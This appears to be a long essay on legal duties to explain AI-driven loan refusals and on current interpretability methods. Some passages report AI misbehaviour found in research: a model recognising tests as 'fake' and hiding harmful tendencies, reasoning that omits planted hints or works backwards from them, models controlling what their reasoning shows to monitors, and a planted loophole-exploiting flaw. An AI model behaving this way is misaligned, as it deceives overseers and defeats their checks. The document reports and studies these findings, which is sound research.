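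Since 20 November 2026, a revised Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a broader right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) points out that it applies whenever automated processing is involved in assessing someone's creditworthiness, even if a human approves the decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. The directive would help someone refused a car loan, but it doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage on a home, so our applicant would have to rely on the GDPR.

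### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer of certain high-risk AI systems to explain the system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". These include systems that assess creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful, and if other EU law does not already provide the same right.

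Article 13 covers the system rather than the decision, and comes nearest of the provisions to requiring interpretable models. High-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Their instructions must cover accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. The words "where applicable" mean that the article doesn't require every system to have such features. A bank that knows what an output measures and how often it is wrong can interpret it well enough to use it properly, even if nobody knows how the network produced it.

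The duty in Article 13 falls on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may not be the model's developer. If a software company builds a loan-screening product on another company's language model, the software company is the provider. If a bank writes instructions that turn a general-purpose model into a loan screener, the bank probably becomes the provider and must then meet Article 13's standard for its own staff. The Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs.

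These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is outside the chapter whose rules the amendment delayed, so an applicant could argue that her right to an explanation began in August 2026. A bank would answer that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying them apply, so she would have to wait until December 2027.

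Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had a separate duty to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since August 2026. However, the duty does not require the developer to explain why the model refused anybody.

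### What frontier developers must disclose

Laws aimed at the largest developers deal with catastrophic risks instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

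New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's transparency chapter includes a standard form for details such as a model's intended uses and training data. Another chapter, for the most capable models, commits developers to assess severe risks before release and report their findings to the EU's AI Office.

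A refused home loan falls far below the thresholds in these rules, and none of them requires a developer to study its model's internals. They can still affect interpretability indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that committed in its framework to examining a model's internal activity for signs of deception before each release would make a voluntary practice legally binding, so a cautious company might promise less.

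### The refused loan, step by step

Suppose the woman applies to a bank in Denver, and her file is complete on 1 March 2027. The bank has until 31 March to notify her. As before, the model outputs "credit history" as the reason for refusing her, and the loan officer signs off.

The bank should check that reason before putting it in the letter, because a letter that repeats a false reason from the model breaks Regulation B. The bank can check by rerunning the application with some of the facts changed. As in the earlier example, the model still denies her if the bank removes only her debts or only her short job history. Suppose the model approves her when the bank removes both. The safest letter then gives both "amount of debts" and "length of employment" as reasons, and Regulation B doesn't require the bank to explain how the model weighed them.

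The bank should also test the neighbourhood figures. If changing them turns the refusal into an approval, the neighbourhood may be a principal reason too, and the bank can't leave it out of the notice just because it is embarrassing. Naming it would give the applicant grounds to ask whether the bank had discriminated against her, which is one of the purposes of the notice.

For all of this, the bank needs the same version of the model it originally used, but not the parameters. If the developer retires that version, Regulation B gives the bank no claim against the developer. Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis of the 2022 circular, stressed that lenders are responsible for the notice even when a third party provides their model. A bank that wants the developer to keep old versions running, or to answer technical questions, has to put that in the contract.

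Colorado law will help the applicant a little. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law covering automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by the AI company xAI, which was pending when the governor signed the law, could delay it. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), the bank will have to disclose that it used AI and show the applicant the data behind the refusal. She will be able to correct errors and ask for a human review. The state has since adopted detailed rules. These also cover what happens after a loan is granted, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and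 Debt Collection* (2026).

The Colorado law also requires developers to give deployers information in a reasonably understandable form, including a system's intended uses and known harmful uses, though it protects trade secrets. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that developers will need a way to tell deployers about important updates, which could matter a good deal to a bank trying to reproduce an old decision.

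This duty may still not cover the company that trained the bank's model. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a "developer" includes anyone who sells a covered decision tool or designs a component for one, but not a company whose component ends up in such a tool without its knowledge. A company that sells a loan-screening model is clearly covered, but one that sells a general language model could reasonably argue that it isn't if the bank turns that model into a loan screener. The applicant also could not easily enforce the duty, because enforcement falls to the attorney general, who until 2030 must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

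If she had applied to a bank in Vienna and the model had in effect made the decision, the GDPR would require the bank to give her an explanation. The bank could tell her that she would have been approved with smaller debts and a longer job history. If the developer ran the model as a processor, it would have to help the bank as far as possible, perhaps by retrieving records of the original request and response. The developer would not have to find out which internal features of the network represented her debts.

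The law therefore requires developers to explain their models only in a weak sense. Developers must increasingly tell other companies what a model is for, where it fails and how they have tested it. A developer that makes decisions about people itself, as a lender or a scoring company does, must also explain those decisions. But if a bank uses a developer's model to refuse a customer, the customer has no general right to an explanation from the developer. The developer's legal duties also fall well short of requiring it to explain how the model works internally.

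### A reason a court will accept

Even a complete account of the computation would not show which reason to give in the letter. For example, an invented scorecard, simple enough to check by hand, awards points for three things, and an applicant needs 60 points to pass. The woman gets 47.

| | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 30 | 32 |
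| Job history | 12 | 15 | 26 |
| Savings | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 47 | 62 | 78 |

The CFPB lets the bank use either column of averages to choose its reasons. She falls furthest short on debts (by 10 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on job history (by 14) when compared with everybody. A letter giving only the largest shortfall could therefore name either one, even though nobody disputes how the scorecard reached 47. The bank can avoid this problem by listing two of the three factors, but when a model uses hundreds, the choice of comparison may determine which reasons the applicant sees.

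The Luxembourg ruling supports a similar conclusion. If a developer managed to trace every calculation behind a refusal and sent the result to the applicant, the account would be accurate but would still fail the legal test, because she could not understand it. A statement that she would have been approved with smaller debts and a longer job history might pass, even though it describes only how the model's answers change with its inputs.

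The law does require the stated reason to be true, however. Both the American phrase "actually considered or scored" and the European "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that the model generated after the fact. But it is hard to prove that a reason is true. In a footnote to the withdrawn circular, the CFPB warned lenders that many explanation methods only approximate a model, and that checking the approximation may be impossible when the model is hard to interpret. In CK's case, the Vienna court similarly feared that if she couldn't check what Dun & Bradstreet told her, any company could give false information and get away with it.

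According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany showed in 2026 that the most popular explanation methods also cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. This fits Krishnan's point that a causal explanation is not a justification. To contest the decision itself, the applicant needs evidence on whether people with her debts usually repay.

Better interpretability would help most in determining whether the reasons in the bank's letter are true. If researchers could reliably detect which facts a model had used, a court could compare their findings with those reasons, and a bank that had relied on the model's own explanation would be in a weaker position. This would not require a change to the wording of Regulation B.

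## How much of a current model can be explained

Researchers can sometimes find out which facts a language model used and how it combined them, but not reliably enough to settle whether a bank's letter gave the true reasons for refusing a loan. They also disagree about how much they understand. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, introduces the subject by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. In October 2026 a researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in such models. Both could be right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together.

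### Neurons that respond to several things

When a model processes a loan application, each layer computes thousands of numbers for every word. These numbers, the model's internal activity, depend on the application's contents, while the parameters are the same for every applicant. Anyone who has the parameters can record the activity, or alter it partway through the calculation to see whether the answer changes.

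A neuron is a unit that contributes one number to this activity. Early attempts to explain neurons individually, by finding which texts make each one respond strongly, had poor results. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, mentions neurons in image models that respond to things as unrelated as poetry and dice. It also describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

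The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and must represent debts, job history and savings. It could use the outputs (0, 1) for debts, (0.87, −0.5) for job history and (−0.87, −0.5) for savings. The second neuron gives −0.5 for both job history and savings, so someone watching only that neuron couldn't tell them apart, but someone who saw both outputs and knew all three pairs could. This fails when job history and savings come up together, because their pairs add up to (0, −1), which looks like the opposite of debts. A large model can still work this way because most concepts are irrelevant to any given text, so such collisions are rare.

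### Looking for one thing with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one thing from a model's internal activity. To detect whether an applicant lives in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood, a researcher would run a few thousand applications through the model, record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, and label each list "yes" or "no". A simple procedure then gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for "yes" and low for "no". The researcher then tests the probe on new applications. Careful researchers also try the procedure on arbitrary labels, because a probe powerful enough to learn those may be working out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model's activity.

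Probes take little compute and are often very accurate, but their results are easy to overinterpret. If this one works, the model's activity contains information about the neighbourhood, but the model may not have used that information when it refused the loan. To find out, the researcher can remove the pattern that the probe detects and run the application again. If the refusal becomes an approval, the neighbourhood probably mattered, unless removing the pattern also damaged something else.

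*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes limited to one or a few neurons to study how language models store different kinds of information. The early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, as superposition predicts. The middle layers seemed to have individual neurons dedicated to broader features of the context, which was an early sign that studying single neurons might still be worthwhile.

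A probe also detects only what somebody thought to look for. A bank worried about neighbourhoods would have no reason to build a probe for the formality of an applicant's writing, although Arcuschin and colleagues found that formality can shift a decision too.

### Making a list of features

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break a model's internal activity into separate, nameable features that nobody has to choose in advance.

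1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its activity at one layer.
2. The autoencoder turns each record into a much longer list of features, most of them at zero, and tries to rebuild the record from that list.
3. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt record and also penalises the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each record with only a few.
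4. Researchers, or another model, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.
5. They test the name by raising or lowering the feature inside the original model and watching the output.

In the standard version, the third step minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|f|, where x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f is the strength of each feature. The researcher chooses λ. No value is ideal, because raising λ shortens the descriptions but leaves more out, and the accurate descriptions produced by a low λ are too long for anybody to read.

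In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The largest of its three autoencoders had about 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to insecure code, flattery and deception, though the researchers cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

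The list of features in "Scaling Monosemanticity", a 2024 Anthropic paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, was far from complete. Reconstructing the model's activity from the features left up to 35% of the variation unexplained. About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

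Later work questioned whether such features always reflect what a model has learned. When researchers trained autoencoders on models whose parameters were still random, the standard readability scores were about the same as for trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists several other faults. Some features are duplicates, and retraining an autoencoder from another random start may produce different features. There is also *absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. For example, a feature for debt might not activate on student loans because a separate feature represents them. An auditor who checked only the debt feature would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored an applicant's student loans.

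In March 2025, Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with probes on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity, including requests disguised in ways that the training examples did not cover. A simple probe on the raw activity was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature could not properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about twenty features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse than one on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

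AxBench supports this result. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on the benchmark, which is cited in *Methodological disaster zone*, a page of annotated rap lyrics that mock the field's methods.

Still, DeepMind's task suited probes because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. An autoencoder is more useful when something is wrong with a model and nobody knows what. Anthropic has kept working on autoencoders, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson called the method valuable in *Circuits Updates* and presented a new version. But an autoencoder's features are weak evidence about why a particular loan was refused unless somebody also changes them and reruns the application.

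### Tracing how one answer came about

Circuit tracing tries to show how one feature leads to another, which a list of features does not show, for one prompt at a time. Researchers build a replacement model that uses nameable features in place of the original's neurons. They run a prompt through it and calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. They draw the results as a diagram, with arrows from the words of the prompt, through intermediate features, to the output. They remove the weak arrows, group similar features, and check the diagram by changing those features in the original model.

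Anthropic published a collection of these diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows that the model used an intermediate step that it did not write out. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that the same research traced how Haiku planned ahead when writing poetry.

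The researchers estimate that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are mostly successes, and even those capture only part of what the model computed. The prompts were also much shorter than a mortgage file, which runs to thousands of words. A person took several hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words.

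Two further gaps matter for a loan decision. First, a replacement model only approximates the original. In Anthropic's tests on a smaller model, the two picked the same next word about half the time. The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt to make them agree, and nobody has explained what the corrections contain. Second, the diagrams don't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each point, so they can't show a bank why the model drew on an applicant's address at all.

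### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a simpler way to read a model's activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the lens to look for the words that a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

The researchers take one layer and calculate how a tiny change in its activity would shift the activity in the last layer, both at the same word and at all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 varied prompts, which leaves the general tendency of a pattern to bring a word to the model's output, whatever the subject happens to be. To read the activity h from a new prompt, they compute

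softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where J is the averaged table, "norm" rescales the result, and W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for each word. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading is a short list of the words that score highest.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the request nor the answer. Other readings are more relevant to safety. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed the patterns for those words, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that the test would otherwise have missed. This supports Amodei's argument that tests of behaviour can mislead.

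Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens reads to the small part of brain activity that people can describe, which includes a plan to go shopping but not the automatic control of posture. Outsiders have taken the method seriously, though not all of them accept the comparison. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which include a replication by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method is clearly finding something significant and helping to make models safer, whether or not the brain analogy holds.

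The basic version of the lens detects only concepts that match a single token, so it would have trouble with "short job history". The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since reduced the noise by sorting the activity into groups and largely discarding the groups that give poor readings. They report that their version more reliably recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

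More fundamentally, the lens cannot read most of the model's features. When researchers suppress the part it can read, the model can still write fluently, but it gets worse at complex reasoning. If the lens showed "Hispanic" while the bank's model was processing our applicant's address, the bank would have good reason to investigate, but it could not conclude from the word's absence that her neighbourhood had played no part.

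### Whether most neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are both based on the belief that a network's neurons are too tangled for people to study directly. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, who had helped to create this belief, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly a mistake. Some of the best-known evidence for it came from his earlier work on InceptionV1, an image model with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) says he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that the two have in common.

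He also re-examined the model's last layer, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, one would expect the smaller networks to pack unrelated things together instead.

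Language models matter more for this dispute, but his evidence on them is less complete. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he examined "neuron poles", which are roughly the two directions, positive and negative, in which each neuron can respond. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters and promises the details in a companion paper. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, so the new figures would be a very large increase if they hold up.

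Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's function expands in steps that each make sense. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

The figures depend a lot on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and an auditor could call that one job or several. Ignoring weak responses makes neurons look more specialized. Cammarata warns against treating any single score as precise, and says he included a number because early readers felt lost without one.

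Other researchers have been less enthusiastic. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before, and Nanda described it as interesting but not a big update. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

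Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things. Labels for all of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons would describe what each one does, but they wouldn't explain why the model produced a particular output. That also requires knowing what the neurons do in combination, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question. Even on his figures, there would be more than 30,000 neurons that nobody understands, and some of them could have contributed to the output.

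His essay is therefore better evidence about how quickly research could move than about what anyone can explain now. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly instead of training an approximation and arguing over its accuracy. In their survey, Barez and colleagues are more cautious about what any of this work has achieved for safety. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen.

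### Why written reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning in plain English, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is not by itself an explanation. The paper considers written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the factors that made an important difference and correctly describes how they led to the answer. The reasoning does not have to describe every calculation.

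Researchers can test, without looking inside a model, whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If they replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the model did not depend on that step. They can also add a false hint to the question. For example, the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm is 30 cm, but the hint might be that 5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm. If the model now answers 32 cm without mentioning the hint, its written reasoning has left out the real cause of its answer.

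In published tests that planted hints to the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not apply to current models. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate how unreliable models' explanations are, because a model that doesn't mention a hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly.

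Researchers can also use circuit tracing to check a model's account of its reasoning against the calculation it performed. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, together with features that did ordinary addition. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the table. In another example, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit.

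Models can also make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it without saying so. For example, a model might write that a triangle's longest side is 16 cm, then use the correct value, 13 cm, in the next line. Its final answer is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps.

Many researchers overlook these problems. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of how a model reached its answers. So did 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 papers on law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to conclude much about lenders.

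Some researchers still consider chains of thought useful for communication and monitoring, but future models may write out less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Deciding a loan application is easier than these problems, so a bank that buys a newer model cannot assume that its written reasoning will include the steps that led to a refusal.

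### What anyone can explain at the end of 2026

How much of a current model can be explained depends on which of the four kinds of explanation is meant. In the table, "with effort" means that skilled people can produce that kind of explanation for some models and some cases, usually with access to the model's parameters.

| | Routine | Possible with effort | Beyond anyone today |
|---|---|---|---|
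| The whole mechanism | Labelling many of an open model's neurons or features | Working out a very small network, or an isolated skill in a large one | A complete account of a commercial model that predicts how it will treat new cases |
| One output | Changing facts in the input and rerunning it | Tracing the main steps for a short prompt, or testing whether one suspected factor mattered | A complete and verified list of the reasons for a decision on a long file |
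| The model's own account | Obtaining it and reading it for warning signs | Testing it with planted hints, altered steps and internal evidence | Certifying that a particular account is true and leaves nothing important out |
| Documentation | Recording training methods, intended uses and error rates | Estimating which training examples led to a behaviour | Listing every way in which the model could fail |

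The explanations in the last column are not yet feasible, and more money this year would probably not change that. But infeasibility is a poor excuse for omitting anything in the first column, such as rerunning our applicant's file with smaller debts or a different address.

A developer's choices matter most in the middle column. Suppose the bank reruns the application with another address and the refusal becomes an approval. The developer could build a probe for the ethnic make-up of a neighbourhood, remove the pattern it detects and see whether the address still has the same effect. It could also use a Jacobian lens to read the activity as the model processes the address. If both methods pointed to ethnicity, the bank would have serious evidence of discrimination. If neither did, the address might still have mattered for another reason, such as local house prices, or the methods might have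 missed something. This is specialist work that nobody could do for every letter a bank sends, but a developer could do it for a sample of decisions or in response to a serious complaint.

Even if researchers eventually produced a complete account of a model's mechanism, people might not understand it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) quotes the physicist Mario Krenn, who expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, although he thinks new tools could break them into manageable pieces. To teach people what a network has learned, Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave chess grandmasters puzzles built around concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system. Their performance on the puzzles improved, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's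 moves, but it was hard to judge how fully. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and a loan applicant or her lawyer would need a much simpler explanation.

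## Whether a developer is excused because explanation is not yet possible

Nobody can yet give a complete account of how a large commercial model works, and a developer can turn that fact into an excuse.

1. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. Developers cannot fully explain their models.
3. So developers have no duty to fully explain their models.

Philosophers call the first premise "ought implies can" and usually trace it to Immanuel Kant. It is why we don't blame a passer-by who can't swim for failing to pull a child out of a lake. The second premise is true at present, and the conclusion follows. But it excuses developers only from what they cannot do. The passer-by still has to call for help, and a developer that cannot explain a whole model can still test how it treats applicants from different neighbourhoods.

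Being unable to explain a model is also a much better excuse in some cases than in others. A developer may be unable to explain its model however much it spends, or only unable to explain it for the amount it is willing to spend. It may be unable to do so this year but able to in ten years, or unable only because of the kind of model it chose to build.

### A duty to try

A doctor who cannot cure a patient still has to examine her, treat her symptoms and keep up with the research. Developers could have a similar duty to work towards explanations they cannot yet give, provided the work has some chance of succeeding.

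In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought success was more likely if other companies joined in. A developer that shares these views can say that explanation is not yet possible, but it cannot claim that working towards it is pointless.

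An OpenAI team working on readable models acknowledges that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, no amount of money would make a complete explanation possible. But researchers could hardly discover this without seriously trying to explain the models, and they might still learn a lot about particular faults by trying.

A company can pretend to fulfil a duty to try by hiring a few researchers and publishing an occasional blog post, so outsiders need something they can check. Amodei describes an exercise that might help, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. A developer could repeat the exercise before each major release and publish how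 many planted flaws its investigators found. Finding most of them would not prove that the investigators could find a flaw that arose naturally, but a company that never ran the test would struggle to show that it was trying.

### An inability the developer chose

In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong described a man who promises to meet a friend at six o'clock. At five he goes to a cinema more than an hour away from the meeting place because he wants to see the film. He can then no longer keep his promise, but it would be strange if he could cancel a duty just by making himself unable to fulfil it. Some philosophers conclude that "ought" does not strictly imply "can". Others think the duty lapses but the man is to blame for going to the cinema, so he owes his friend an apology on either view.

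Critics can say the same about a developer that chose to build an opaque model. The comparison works only if the developer could have built a readable model that would do the same job tolerably well, just as the man could have stayed in town. Such a model often exists for decisions based on tables of facts, but for language the evidence is much less favourable to the critics.

### When a few rules do as well

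In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent meaningful things such as age or income. She argues that complex methods often do no better than simple ones on such data once it is properly prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to understand the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it led the team to errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

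Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for these people:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, produced the list by minimising

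share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer rules. With λ at 0.005, a rule is included only if it reduces the error rate by at least half a percentage point.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS on data that the news organisation ProPublica gathered in Florida. Over ten rounds of testing, the lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. That difference is well within the variation between rounds, so the two effectively tied. COMPAS was wrong about a third of the time, so matching it is a modest achievement. The rules were also no fairer than COMPAS. Both methods wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. But with the rules, a defendant's lawyer can see exactly which facts led to the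 prediction and argue about whether a court should use them.

Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that people often make typing errors when entering answers for COMPAS. If each of the 130 answers had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their file.

The company that sells COMPAS could not be excused on the grounds that explanation is not yet possible. People designed the score by hand, and it is opaque because the company keeps it secret. Rudin says the documentation suggests that others could follow the calculation if the company published it.

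Rudin's evidence does not show that a simple model will always be good enough. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* found a gap in credit scoring that lenders were unwilling to accept. Readable models can also take more work, because a subject expert has to decide what would make the model readable, and finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute, but many organisations have nobody trained to do this work.

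Still, her argument is a problem for the bank that refused our applicant. Most of the applicant's file is a table of debts, income and time in her job. If the bank gave that table to a language model and now cannot say why the model refused her, it has put itself in the position of the man at the cinema. It could have used a scorecard, or at least built one to see how much accuracy it would lose. The developer may also share some of the blame if it advertised its model for screening loans.

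### What a readable language model costs

A scorecard cannot draft a contract or answer a customer's email, so a developer of language models would need another alternative. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to create one by removing most of a network's connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

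The researchers trained these models on Python code and studied them on 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers could draw the whole mechanism, which has 12 components and 9 connections. One component detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and a later step carries that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the mechanisms were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

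The researchers could also use what they had learned to predict mistakes. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. They found that it decided by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and when they tested one, it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This meets the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding a network.

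But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost $50 million to train, an equally good sparse one would cost between $5 billion and $50 billion. Gao and colleagues expect better engineering to narrow this gap somewhat, but they think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Working out each mechanism by hand took them about a day, even though they had picked ones that looked simple.

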